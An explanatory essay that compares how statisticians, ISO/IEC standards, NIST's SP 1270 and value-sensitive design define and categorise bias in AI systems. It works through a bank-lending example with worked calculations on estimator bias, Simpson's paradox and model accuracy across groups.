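# What "bias" means in AI: the definitions and categories of ISO, NIST and value-sensitive design

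## The three frameworks and the statistical meaning of bias

The word "bias" has several meanings in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Statisticians use it for an estimate that is consistently too high or too low. International standards bodies use it for any systematic difference in how a system handles people or things. Ethicists and most of the public use it to mean unfairness. A system can be biased in one of these senses but not the others, so two people who agree on all the facts about a system may still disagree about whether it is biased.

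A lending model can be called biased in three different senses. Suppose a bank uses software to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan, and lends to those who score above a cut-off. An analyst compares the scores with what borrowers later did and finds them six percentage points too high on average. A second reviewer notices that the software approves salaried applicants more often than self-employed ones with the same income, which is a difference in treatment whether or not anyone objects to it. A third finds that the people the bank turns away live mostly in a district that lenders shunned for decades, and calls this unjust. All three will call the software "biased", but fixing the first problem may not address the other two. Lending is an ordinary use of AI, and the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of US national banks, lists credit decisions first among the uses of AI (which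 it calls "super intelligence") that its framework for bank examiners covers.

The bank's software is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a class, here acceptable or unacceptable risk. The program derives its sorting rule from training data, in this case records of past loans. Each record carries a label, the answer that the program should learn to give, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using as a reason to treat people worse.

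Machine-learning researchers also use "inductive bias" to mean the assumptions that let a model generalize beyond its training data, such as the assumption that applicants with similar incomes and debts will repay at similar rates. Without such assumptions, a model could look up borrowers already in its records but would have no basis for scoring a new one.

### Where the three definitions come from

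*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) gives the broadest definition of bias, as a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, prepared the report through their joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42.

The "TR" in TR 24027 stands for "technical report". ISO's international standards provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity, while its technical reports inform readers, for example with survey data or an account of the state of the art, and specify no requirements. A company can therefore use the vocabulary and methods of TR 24027, but it cannot pass or fail it. The report has still spread beyond ISO and IEC. The British standards catalogue lists ISO/IEC's 2021 edition as current, the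 European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it under the same title (CEN/CLC, 2023), and Singapore Standards (2026) now offers a national edition.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds without settling on one definition to cover them all. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) presents these categories, drawing on a literature review, a workshop and public comments. Schwartz and colleagues describe the work as a first step towards detailed guidance. Following it is voluntary, and they state that it creates no legal requirement and no defence under any law.

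Their publication belongs to a series around NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the framework as including the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" for super intelligence).

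Value-sensitive design is a method for designing technology, with roots in computer ethics. Its practitioners ask from the start of a project whose values and interests a system will affect. Its account of bias goes back to a 1996 article by Batya Friedman, an information scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, who used the word only for computer systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly. Value-sensitive design has no committee and issues no standards, so the article, like other academic work, has authority only as long as researchers find its argument sound and its categories useful.

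None of these sources, then, can oblige anyone to use its definition of "bias." If a contract or an audit report uses the word without defining it, readers have to guess what the writer meant.

### Statistical bias

Statistics had a technical meaning for the word well before AI did. Suppose a statistician wants to know what share of all loan applicants in a large region would repay. Nobody can observe this directly, so the statistician estimates it from a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different figure. Now imagine drawing sample after sample by the same procedure and averaging all the estimates. That long-run average is the expected value, written E[estimate], and statistical bias is its distance from the truth:

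Bias = E[estimate] − true value

A positive result means that the procedure comes out too high on average, and a negative one that it comes out too low. The error in any single estimate has two parts:

estimate − true value = (E[estimate] − true value) + (estimate − E[estimate])

The first bracket is the bias, or systematic error, and it is the same every time. The second is random error. It changes from sample to sample and averages out to zero. Schwartz and colleagues draw the line in the same place: random error can distort a result on any one occasion but balances out over many, while bias goes on distorting in the same direction. Squaring both sides and averaging gives a measure of overall accuracy, in which the variance is the average squared random error:

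mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose 60% of the region's applicants are salaried and 40% are self-employed, and that 90% of the salaried and 70% of the self-employed would repay. The true repayment rate is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. The bank does not know this rate, so it estimates it from its own files. These are a skewed sample, in which 90% of past borrowers were salaried because branch staff found them easier to process. ISO/IEC call this a convenience sample, meaning data chosen because they were easy to obtain, with no assurance that they were representative. The expected estimate from the files is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%, which is above the true rate by six percentage points, so the bias is +6 percentage points.

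More data of the same sort will not help. If the bank samples 100 files, the estimate will typically fall about three points to either side of 88%. With 10,000 files the typical scatter shrinks to a third of a point, but the estimates are still centred on 88% rather than the true 82%. A random sample of only 100 applicants from the whole region would be more accurate, with a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of a little under four points, against six for the 10,000 files. A biased procedure can also produce a correct estimate by luck, since a batch of 100 files might happen to contain exactly 82 people who repaid. Bias in this sense is a property of the procedure, and nobody can detect it from a single result.

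The bank can sometimes correct the skew. If it knows that the true mix is 60 to 40, it can weight each group's repayment rate accordingly, which brings the estimate back to 82%. This works only if the self-employed people in the files are like those outside them. If staff had lent only to the most secure self-employed people, and 80% of them had repaid, reweighting would give 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%. That is still four percentage points too high, and the bank could not detect the error from its files.

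An average can also hide errors that cancel out. A model that gives every applicant in the region a score of 82% is eight points too low for the salaried and twelve too high for the self-employed. Because 60% of applicants are salaried and 40% are self-employed, these errors cancel, and the model has no statistical bias for the region as a whole. A claim that a model is statistically unbiased must therefore specify the population.

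ISO/IEC define this older meaning separately from their general definition. They describe statistical bias as a "consistent numerical offset in an estimate relative to the true underlying value" and call such an offset inherent to most estimates. The entry comes from ISO 20501, a standard on the statistics of strength tests for ceramics, which suggests how little moral weight the word carries in this use. For example, the obvious way to estimate a population's variance is to average the squared distances from the sample mean, but the result is too low on average. With five observations from a population whose variance is 100, the expected estimate is 80. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sum of squared distances by four instead of five.

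In March 2022, Schwartz and colleagues gave ISO's definition of bias as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth", citing a statistical vocabulary from 2006. SC 42 had published a much broader definition four months earlier. Readers who meet the phrase "the ISO definition of bias" therefore need to know which document the writer means.

The 2006 wording highlights a practical problem, because the formula requires a true value and the bank seldom has one. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Analysts use a reference value instead, usually the labels in the records, and if those labels are wrong, the calculated bias is wrong too.

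### An exact prediction of an unjust record

Suppose loan officers approved 80% of applicants from one district and 50% from another, although people in both were equally likely to repay. The bank trains a classifier on these decisions, with "approved" and "refused" as the labels. If the classifier matches the labels accurately, it will approve 80% of applicants in the first district and 50% in the second. Its statistical bias measured against the labels is zero in both districts, and it will continue the officers' practice.

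Changing the model's target to repayment, as a statistician may reasonably suggest, would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the officers also charged higher interest in the second district, and the extra cost pushed some borrowers into default, so that 72% repaid there against 80% in the first. A model that predicts 72% for the second district would be right about repayment, which is what the bank wants to know. It would have no statistical bias relative to any label the bank could reasonably pick, but the lower figure would still be a result of how the officers treated the district.

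The bank might answer that the injustice lies in the old interest rates and that an accurate forecast only reflects their effect. That is a reasonable account of where the wrong began, but it doesn't settle what the bank may do with the forecast. If the bank refuses more people in the second district because of the 72%, the officers' conduct harms the same borrowers twice. If it raises their scores to 80% to make up for the past, it deliberately introduces a statistical bias of eight percentage points. ISO/IEC acknowledge that reducing societal bias can mean introducing or increasing statistical bias.

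The true value may also depend on the bank's own policy. If the bank offers the second district ordinary interest rates, repayment there may rise to 80%, and the estimate of 72% that was exact under the old terms will be eight points too low. ISO/IEC also recognise that a prediction can change the conditions in which later predictions have to hold. The statistician can calculate how far each estimate lies from the repayment rate under each set of terms, but the formula cannot determine which terms the bank ought to offer, because that depends on what the bank owes its applicants.

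Schwartz and colleagues likewise find the statistical view too narrow to cover the full range of risks from AI. They point out that statistical bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate, as it did in the bank's files, where staff had only favoured applications that were easier to process.

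## Bias as a difference in treatment: ISO/IEC

ISO/IEC define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". They add in a note that treatment is "any kind of action, including perception, observation, representation, prediction or decision". Neither the definition nor the note refers to harm, prejudice or intent. Software that sorts galaxies into types is therefore biased by this definition, and ISO/IEC give galaxy classification as an example of bias that has no adverse effect on anyone.

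Because treatment includes perception and representation, bias can enter before anyone makes a decision. Suppose the bank's scanner misreads handwritten forms more often than typed ones. Suppose also that its database has no code for seasonal work, so clerks enter fruit pickers as unemployed. Both are systematic differences in treatment, even if the bank lends to all of these people.

The difference in treatment must be systematic, so a clerk's error in typing one applicant's income doesn't count. It must also be relative to how others are treated. If the bank's model scores every applicant six percentage points too high, it has a statistical bias but treats everyone the same. ISO/IEC define a "group" broadly, as a subset of objects linked by shared characteristics, so both women and people who apply on Tuesdays count as groups.

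### Wanted and unwanted bias

ISO/IEC says that bias can have a positive, neutral or negative impact. A hiring system that deliberately favours an underrepresented gender is an example of positive impact, and a self-driving car that confuses two types of obstacle but would avoid either one is an example of neutral impact. The same difference in treatment can be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another. Profiling people by age may be unacceptable in job applications, for example, but age can be critical in decisions about medical treatment.

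Only unwanted bias needs correction. ISO/IEC call bias "desired" if the system needs it to meet its objectives, and "unwanted" if it does not. Whether a bias is unwanted therefore depends on what the organisation was trying to do. If the bank wants to lend to everyone likely to repay, and its software turns down fruit pickers who would have repaid, the bias against fruit pickers is unwanted.

Now suppose the bank's managers want to keep avoiding the district that lenders have shunned for decades. Software that refuses people there meets its objectives, so on a literal reading its bias is desired. The bank's conduct can still be unfair in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, but the criticism then has to rest on the concept of fairness, which ISO/IEC treat separately and much less precisely.

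### Bias and fairness

ISO/IEC use "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of an AI system, and "fairness" or "unfairness" for its outcome, or more exactly its possible impact on society. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, explain that the outcome is the effect of using a system, not the output it produces. On this reading, a bank's refusal of a loan is an output, and the applicant's resulting failure to open a shop is an outcome.

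The distinction between bias and unfairness is hard to maintain because the note to the definition counts predictions and decisions as treatment. Refusing an application can therefore be an instance of bias, and most applicants would also see the fairness of that refusal as the point in dispute. ISO/IEC also blur the distinction by giving a hiring system that favours one gender as an example of bias with a negative effect.

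ISO/IEC also seem undecided about whether to define fairness. In clause 5.1 they write that fairness "can be described as" a treatment, behaviour or outcome that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. In clause 5.3 they state that the document "does not define the term fairness", because its meaning varies with culture, generation, geography and political opinion. The two passages are compatible if the first is only a rough description, but quoting it as "the ISO definition of fairness" overstates what ISO/IEC claim.

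The description would not work well as a definition anyway. Lenders had an established norm of avoiding the shunned district, so a bank that respected the norm would meet the first half of the description and, presumably, fail the second. Readers can't apply the second half unless they already know which discrimination is unjust.

What ISO/IEC offer in place of a definition is a list of five kinds of impact that people may perceive as unfair:

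- **Unfair allocation:** the system withholds opportunities or resources from some people, such as loans.
- **Unfair quality of service:** it works less well for some people, even if it denies them nothing.
- **Stereotyping:** it reinforces existing stereotypes.
- **Denigration:** it behaves in a derogatory or demeaning way.
- **Over- or under-representation:** it shows some people too often or too rarely, or leaves them out altogether.

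ISO/IEC observe that biased inputs do not always lead to unfair predictions, and that unfair predictions are not always caused by bias. For example, a bank that charged every borrower the same hidden fee would be unfair but not biased, because it would treat them all alike.

ISO/IEC also don't think that better design can always satisfy everyone. They imagine software that awards scholarships to graduate students. An admissions officer wants the awards to be fairly distributed across regions, while a professor wants one for a particular deserving student in a particular field. Both wishes are legitimate, and there may be no design that grants both. ISO/IEC advise being open about the priorities and assumptions behind the choice.

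### Do classifiers need bias?

ISO/IEC also make a stronger claim, that classification algorithms "cannot function without bias". They extend it to clustering algorithms, which sort inputs into groups without any labels to learn from. Their reason is that an algorithm which treated all subgroups equally would have to give every input the same label. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

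1. A classifier has to give different labels to different inputs.
2. Labelling an input is a way of treating it, since treatment includes prediction.
3. Inputs that share any characteristic form a subgroup.
4. Treating all subgroups equally means giving them all the same label.

If all four premises hold, a classifier that treats all subgroups equally has only one class and is useless. The argument is valid, and the first two premises are hard to dispute, given the note on treatment. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on the other two.

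The third premise holds only because ISO/IEC use "group" so broadly. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts, 60 in each have low debts, and the bank approves exactly those people. It treats people with low debts differently from people with high debts, as it must to classify anyone, but it approves 60% of applicants in each district. The argument therefore proves that a working classifier treats some subgroups differently, but not that it must favour one district, sex or ethnic group over another.

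The fourth premise is true if "equally" means "with the same result" but false if it means "by the same rule", because a bank can approve everyone whose debts are below a third of their income and still end up with two classes. Many people who ask for equal treatment want the same rule for everyone, and the argument does not apply to their demand.

Barr and colleagues restate the argument using a program that predicts which offenders will reoffend. They write that no model can do this unless it is allowed to distinguish between offenders systematically. That is true, but the program needs to distinguish future reoffenders from other offenders. Such programs became controversial over a separate question, whether they may also treat black and white offenders differently.

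The argument makes it easy to confuse telling inputs apart with treating social groups differently. ISO/IEC avoid this confusion themselves, and immediately add that someone would have to investigate whether the effect of the bias is positive, neutral or negative. But a supplier whose software disadvantages women could truthfully quote ISO/IEC as saying that classifiers cannot function without bias, and a customer who took "bias" in its everyday sense would conclude that nobody could have done better.

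*Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) uses two expressions where ISO/IEC use one. A simple neural network "discriminates between" apples and cucumbers by their shape and colour, and nobody objects, because these are relevant to telling them apart. "Capital D Discrimination" means distinguishing by something irrelevant, such as a person's sex in a hiring decision. Separating the two by relevance works well in easy cases but helps less with the district where 72% of borrowers repay, against 80% elsewhere, because earlier loan officers charged them too much. The district is relevant to predicting repayment, but many people would still object to the bank using it.

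*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a definition of bias almost opposite to ISO/IEC's, on which a system is more biased the less its output depends on its input. A classifier that put everything in one class would be as biased as possible by this definition, but would have no bias by ISO/IEC's.

### Where unwanted bias comes from

ISO/IEC sort the sources of unwanted bias into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. In *Operationalising AI bias standards*, Smith (2023), a delegate who works on these standards, counts 23 types of bias in the ISO/IEC document, but the three groups have 24 headings in total, including a catch-all for "other sources of data bias".

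Human cognitive bias occurs when people process and interpret information. Several of its nine types concern how people see groups:

- Group attribution bias is the assumption that what is true of one member is true of them all.
- In-group bias is partiality towards one's own group.
- Out-group homogeneity bias is the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than they are.
- Implicit bias works through associations that people may not notice in themselves.

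Two more biases affect how people use a system. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and ignore contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. ISO/IEC define confirmation bias as favouring predictions that agree with what someone already believes. The remaining headings are societal bias, requirements bias and rule-based system design, which covers systems whose rules people write by hand. An expert may write rules that suit people like themselves and not the system's users, which ISO/IEC attribute to in-group bias.

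Data bias includes statistical bias, faults in labels and labelling, non-representative sampling, missing features and labels, data processing, and distributed training, in which a model learns from data held in several places. Gaps in data are often not random. Barr and colleagues point out that members of protected groups may withhold information for fear that someone will use it against them. If a developer deletes every column with many gaps, the model loses much of what it could have learned about those groups.

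Two further kinds of data bias, Simpson's paradox and data aggregation, come from combining groups. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern reverses when an analyst merges the data. Suppose the bank's northern branch approves 72 of 80 applications for small loans (90%) and 6 of 20 for large ones (30%), while its southern branch approves 19 of 20 small loans (95%) and 28 of 80 large ones (35%). The southern branch approves a higher share of both kinds of loan, but it approves only 47% of applications overall, compared with 78% in the north, because most of its customers ask for large loans.

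Aggregation bias is a false conclusion about individuals drawn from data about groups. Barr and colleagues give the example of income and crime. Women on average earn less than men and reoffend less, so someone who compared only the averages for men and women might conclude that higher earners reoffend more. Among individuals, higher earners probably reoffend less.

Engineering decisions are the choices developers make when building a model, including its features (the measurable properties it uses), learning algorithm and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training). A harmless-looking feature can have a large effect. For example, ISO/IEC describe software that favours applicants with years of continuous employment, which disadvantages carers returning to work. The other headings are informativeness, model bias and model interaction. Barr and colleagues equate model bias with the effect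 of minimising average error, which makes a model fit the most typical members of a population best.

ISO/IEC draw causal arrows between the three groups. Human cognitive bias can lead to data bias or to biased engineering decisions, and either can produce unwanted bias in the system. In one of their examples, societal bias in ordinary language makes the training text that developers collect unrepresentative. A word-embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers, learns from this text and can amplify the bias. If developers then use those numbers as features in a second model, the bias enters that model through an engineering decision.

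Unwanted bias can also arise without human prejudice. If a sensor fails and produces wild readings, a model trained on them can become biased.

All of ISO/IEC's arrows point towards the system, which Barr and colleagues see as a difference from the research literature. Researchers usually describe a loop in which data affect the algorithm, the algorithm affects its users, and the users' behaviour produces the next round of data. Describing the bank's case requires this loop, because if its software refuses fruit pickers, they never get a chance to repay, and next year's training data contain even fewer of them. ISO/IEC's arrows help an engineer trace a fault back to its source, but they don't show how the system's own decisions can become a source of faults.

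### What counts as data bias

ISO/IEC define data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to AI systems that "perform better or worse for different ...". This definition is based on unequal performance, whereas their general definition of bias is based only on unequal treatment.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same records. Suppose again that loan officers approved 80% of applicants in one district and 50% in another, although 80% of applicants in each would have repaid. A classifier that perfectly reproduces these decisions treats the districts differently, so it is biased in the general sense. But if the bank measures performance by agreement with the officers, the classifier performs equally well in both districts, and the records have no data bias.

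If the bank measures performance by who would have repaid, the same records do contain data bias. In the second district, only 20 of every 100 applicants would have defaulted, but the classifier refuses 50, so it turns away at least 30 good borrowers. In the first district, it refuses only 20 of every 100, so it turns away at most 20 good borrowers. Whether the records contain data bias therefore depends on what the bank decides the software is for.

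Barr and colleagues also point out that ISO/IEC trace data bias to technical design decisions and constraints, while most researchers extend the term to data that accurately record unfair conditions. A developer who checked the bank's files only for technical faults could judge them unbiased.

### What the later standards keep and require

Standards bodies that have adopted TR 24027 have kept its 2021 definition. Besides the European and Singaporean editions, there are editions identical to ISO/IEC's text in Australia (2022) and Brazil (2024), and the Bureau of Indian Standards circulated an identical draft in September 2025.

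ISO/IEC (2022) set out the general vocabulary for AI in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 22989, for use in developing other standards and for communication between people with different backgrounds. According to Barr and colleagues, it contains the same description of fairness as TR 24027. The word "bias" is less neutral in at least one entry, where ISO/IEC describe data quality checking as a search for incompleteness, bias and other factors that affect how useful data are. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC (2023) adopted the text "without any modification" as *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, which the national standards organisations of 34 countries must implement.

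ISO/IEC first set requirements in TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Regression here means predicting a number, such as an applicant's future income. TS 12791 is a technical specification, a type of document in which ISO/IEC can set requirements, marked by the word "shall". It takes its types of bias from TR 24027, and Smith listed the 2021 definition of bias among the key terms when he presented the project. In the final draft, on which national members voted in the summer of 2024, ISO/IEC extended "treatment" to cover inaction and widened data bias to include unequal performance for different objects and people as well as groups.

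The final draft contains a long list of duties. For the bank, the main ones would be these:

- **Before development:** identify the people whom unwanted bias could affect, and document the conditions in which the software will operate.
- **Before evaluation:** decide how much error is tolerable, justify the choice, and state it in a form that testers can check.
- **In testing the data:** measure data quality separately for each at-risk group, meaning a group that unwanted bias could harm.
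- **In testing the system:** compare how often its results are correct for different groups, and test extreme inputs for each at-risk group.
- **After release:** keep records, and set criteria for when to repeat the tests.

ISO/IEC require the developer to supply group membership alongside the training data, if the group is identifiable from that data, so that testers can look for bias. In their example, a credit-rating system learns without access to gender, but the developer keeps gender as separate information for testing.

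Some of the suggested remedies are differences in treatment. ISO/IEC mention using different classifiers for different groups to remove unwanted bias, which is itself bias by the 2021 definition. Another technique instead reduces group differences in the predictions. Developers train a second model to identify people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalise the first model until the second can no longer do so.

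The draft sets no limit on how large a difference may be. Suppose the bank decides in advance to tolerate wrongful refusals of up to 30% of good borrowers in any group, and then finds rates of 10% for salaried applicants and 29% for self-employed applicants. It would have to explain the difference, tell the relevant stakeholders about it, and assess and treat the risks it had identified. The stakeholders involved in the decision would have to say whether they were satisfied with the system. But ISO/IEC do not require them to be satisfied, and the 29% rate would still meet the bank's own criterion.

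CEN-CENELEC (2024) adopted the specification within about a month of its publication. ISO/IEC have since begun work on a version for hospitals and other health services, *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare*, which covers problems including decreased model accuracy.

### Is the definition too wide?

A definition that covers galaxies, fruit pickers and Tuesday applicants may be of little use to someone who has to act on it. A loan application with twenty yes-or-no questions allows 2²⁰ (just over a million) different sets of answers, and any useful lending model will score many of them differently. Under this definition, each of these systematic differences is a bias, so an auditor who reports only that the software is biased tells the bank nothing it could not have known before the audit.

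Philosophers have met the same difficulty. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses David Danks and Alex John London's definition of bias as a deviation from a standard, and finds its inclusiveness both a strength and a weakness. It contrasts this with the philosopher Thomas Kelly's proposal that bias, in its critical sense, is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. In that sense, a finding of bias always means that something has gone wrong. The galaxy software would not count as biased, because it breaks no norm.

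The case for ISO/IEC's wider term is that it lets people agree on the facts first. Suppose an auditor finds that the bank approves 61% of salaried applicants and 48% of self-employed applicants with the same incomes. The bank and its critics can agree that this is a difference in treatment, then argue about whether it is justified. If "bias" already meant "unfair", the auditor would have to settle that argument before reporting any bias. An engineer may be the wrong person to settle it.

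Engineers have long used "bias" in neutral senses. Lindloff and Siegert trace one of these to ADALINE, an early neural network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960, where the bias was a constant that shifted the boundary between two classes. The word has since gained so many technical meanings that *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a taxonomy to distinguish them. But *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), which reviews ten years of research, reports that the field still rarely uses "bias" neutrally to mean prior knowledge.

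Fact and judgement are also less separate than they look. Nobody can report a million comparisons, so the auditor has to choose a few, and will probably choose sex and district over the day of the week because discrimination by sex or district would matter more. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* quotes the view that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process", in which researchers judge some behaviour good and other behaviour harmful.

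The wide definition seems defensible for recording what a system does, provided the auditor also names the groups, the size of the difference and the reason for calling it unwanted. No agreed standard exists for deciding when a difference is unwanted. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that policymakers, regulators and scientists have not yet produced a universal blueprint for fair AI, and warns that uncoordinated attempts to make systems fairer can leave some protected groups worse off.

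## Systemic, statistical and human bias: NIST

NIST classifies bias mainly by its source, whereas ISO/IEC define it by what a system does. In Special Publication 1270 (March 2022), Schwartz and colleagues describe three contexts in which people discuss AI bias, then sort bias into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human.

### Three contexts in place of a definition

In the statistical context, people call an AI system biased when it is systematically inaccurate. For this sense, Schwartz and colleagues quote ISO's 2006 wording about deviation from the truth rather than SC 42's newer "systematic difference in treatment". Galaxy-sorting software that never made a mistake would be unbiased by the 2006 wording but biased by the newer one.

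Schwartz and colleagues added the legal context after readers of their draft said that nobody could discuss bias in AI without discussing US discrimination law. In this context, "bias" means what the law forbids, chiefly disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) and disparate impact (a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group). Courts and regulators have no uniform way of measuring either.

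The cognitive and societal context covers the people and organisations around a system. Developers bring their own assumptions when they choose data and models and when they decide whether a task needs AI. Their employer's structure determines who is on the team and who makes the final decisions.

In these contexts, "bias" can refer to inaccurate results, illegal conduct, or the habits of thought and office structures that may lead to either. If the bank's software were six percentage points too generous to everyone, it would be inaccurate but might not break any discrimination law.

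### The three categories

Systemic bias results from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage or devalue others. It can come from "the majority following existing rules or norms", without anyone being prejudiced. Schwartz and colleagues give institutional racism and sexism as the most common examples, and also include everyday infrastructure that disabled people cannot easily use. A bank that takes loan applications only at a counter up a flight of stairs disadvantages wheelchair users, even if none of its clerks is prejudiced against them.

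Statistical and computational bias stems from "errors that result when the sample is not representative of the population". These systematic errors occur in datasets and in the processing that turns data into a model. The category is broader than unrepresentative sampling. For example, the simple estimate of a population's variance is biased even when the sample is random. Schwartz and colleagues also include faults such as overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data as if they were general patterns.

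Human bias consists of systematic errors in thought that come from relying on a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. It often affects how people interpret information, including the output of an AI system, and how they fill in what they do not know. The idea comes from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1970s that people replace hard judgements about probability with easier ones, and that this leads to predictable mistakes.

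A chart in the publication divides the categories further:

| Category | Subgroup | Some of the terms listed |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | (none) | historical, societal, institutional |
| Statistical and computational | Selection and sampling | exclusion, measurement, representation, Simpson's paradox |
| | Processing and validation | error propagation, model selection, survivorship |
| | Use and interpretation | concept drift, data dredging, emergent, feedback loop |
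| Human | Individual | anchoring, automation complacency, confirmation, streetlight effect |
| | Group | deployment, funding, groupthink, sunk cost fallacy |

Several of these terms need explaining:

- Survivorship bias comes from studying only the cases that got through some earlier selection, such as borrowers whom the bank had already approved.
- Concept drift occurs when the relationship a model has learned changes, as when a recession makes a once-safe occupation risky.
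- Data dredging means testing so many hypotheses that some seem to succeed by chance. An analyst who checks 100 irrelevant facts about borrowers at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five of them to appear to predict default.
- Anchoring is staying too close to the first figure one sees.
- The streetlight effect is searching where it is easiest to look.

Schwartz and colleagues do not present the list as complete. It has about two dozen terms each for statistical and human bias but only three for systemic bias, which they say organisations overlook.

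NIST's three definitions have no property in common. Statistical and human biases are errors, while systemic bias is an advantage or disadvantage for social groups, which an institution can produce without making any error. A rule that led lenders to avoid a district for decades, for example, may have worked exactly as they intended. Under NIST's categories, the rule is a systemic bias regardless of the lenders' objectives, whereas ISO/IEC's test of "desired" bias depends on them.

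### Why better data and algorithms are not enough

Schwartz and colleagues call technical remedies vital, and say engineers can transform the data before training, change what the model optimises during training, or adjust its predictions afterwards. The bank could give its few self-employed borrowers more weight, penalise the model for differences between groups, or alter the finished model's scores. But NIST takes a socio-technical view, which considers a system together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, all three remedies can work as intended and still leave the harm in place.

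A dataset can accurately represent a population and still record past discrimination, like the files of the loan officers who favoured one district. Deleting the sensitive column often doesn't help, because a model can infer the missing information from other data. Schwartz and colleagues note that a postcode can reveal race and a browsing history can reveal gender.

Developers also use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things that nobody can observe directly. One health-care model used patients' past medical costs to predict how much care they would need. African Americans with poor access to care had lower past costs, so the model severely underestimated their needs. This could have happened even if every recorded cost was correct. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that AI can be "perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes".

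Other harms depend on conditions outside the software. In a field test, researchers ran an online advertisement for careers in science and technology, which they wanted women to see. Over 20% more men than women saw it, and the gap was largest between the ages of 25 and 54. Women make more household purchasing decisions, so advertisers pay more to reach them, and an algorithm that minimised costs showed the advertisement to more men. Someone inspecting the code would probably have seen that it minimised costs, but not that it would show the advertisement to fewer women.

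Finally, people may use a system for something its developers never intended. The developers of an algorithm for housing homeless people designed it only for preliminary screening, but several US cities used it as a full assessment. The developers began to phase it out.

Schwartz and colleagues conclude that an organisation should first ask whether a problem calls for AI at all. They recommend rejecting a system based on pseudoscience rather than trying to make it unbiased. They describe a hiring product that was supposed to assess personality from video, but gave candidates higher scores when they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Equalising the scores of men and women would not have made them a measure of personality.

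Some of these faults may have technical solutions. For instance, the developers of the health-care model could have predicted illness instead of cost. But they would first have had to know that some patients could not get care, and they could not have learned this from the cost records alone. The examples therefore suggest that finding a fault can require knowledge of the society around the system, not that technology cannot fix it.

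To publicise the report, NIST drew an iceberg with technical biases above the water and human and systemic biases below. The image suggests that the human and systemic biases are the larger part, but the examples show only that these biases exist, not how large a part they are.

### Why awareness does not remove human bias

Schwartz and colleagues expect that neither training staff to recognise human bias nor having a person review the software's decisions will be enough to address it. Reviewers have biases too, and the biases that affect decisions are usually unconscious, so people have little opportunity to correct them as they occur. The mental shortcuts behind these biases are also useful, because nobody could get through a day's work without simplifying some judgements.

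Suppose a loan officer at the bank understands anchoring. The software shows a score of 40 out of 100, and the officer then reads the file. The file may support a score of 70, but the officer, starting from 40, settles on 55 and sincerely believes that this judgement came from the file alone. Understanding anchoring doesn't tell the officer how much the software's score influenced that judgement. The bank could do better by hiding the score until the officer has written down an independent judgement, because this doesn't depend on the officer noticing the score's influence.

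Schwartz and colleagues claim only that awareness "does not ensure control", so it may still help. They also recommend documenting possible sources of human bias, which an organisation can hardly do without noticing them first. At the bank, someone had to know about anchoring before anyone could think of hiding the score.

### Bias over the life of a system

Schwartz and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into four stages: pre-design, design and development, deployment, and test and evaluation. All three categories of bias can enter at each stage, and early decisions affect later ones.

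In pre-design, an organisation frames the problem and looks for data. Suppose the bank's directors tell the team to reduce defaults, and nobody in the room has ever been refused a small loan. The directors count each default as a loss but give no weight to good borrowers turned away. This is a human bias, and also a systemic one if the bank's rules for appointing directors exclude people who have been refused such loans. The team then uses the old loan files because they are readily available, which introduces a statistical bias before anyone has written any code.

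During design and development, the team chooses and trains a model. Schwartz and colleagues observe that developers almost always select the most accurate one, which can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 90% of the bank's test cases are salaried and 10% self-employed. Model A is right about 92% of the salaried and 60% of the self-employed, and model B about 88% and 85%. Their overall accuracy is:

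Model A: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 88.8%

Model B: 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 85% = 87.7%

A team that looks only at the totals will choose model A, even though that model is wrong about four in ten self-employed applicants. Before release, Schwartz and colleagues want a thorough check that the system stays within limits set in advance, and a record of the biases the team identified and what it did about them.

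Once a system is deployed, the people using it add their own biases. Officers may stop checking scores that are usually right. Customers whom a system serves badly may stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, which non-native English speakers are less likely to use. They advise monitoring the system continuously and retraining or withdrawing it if necessary.

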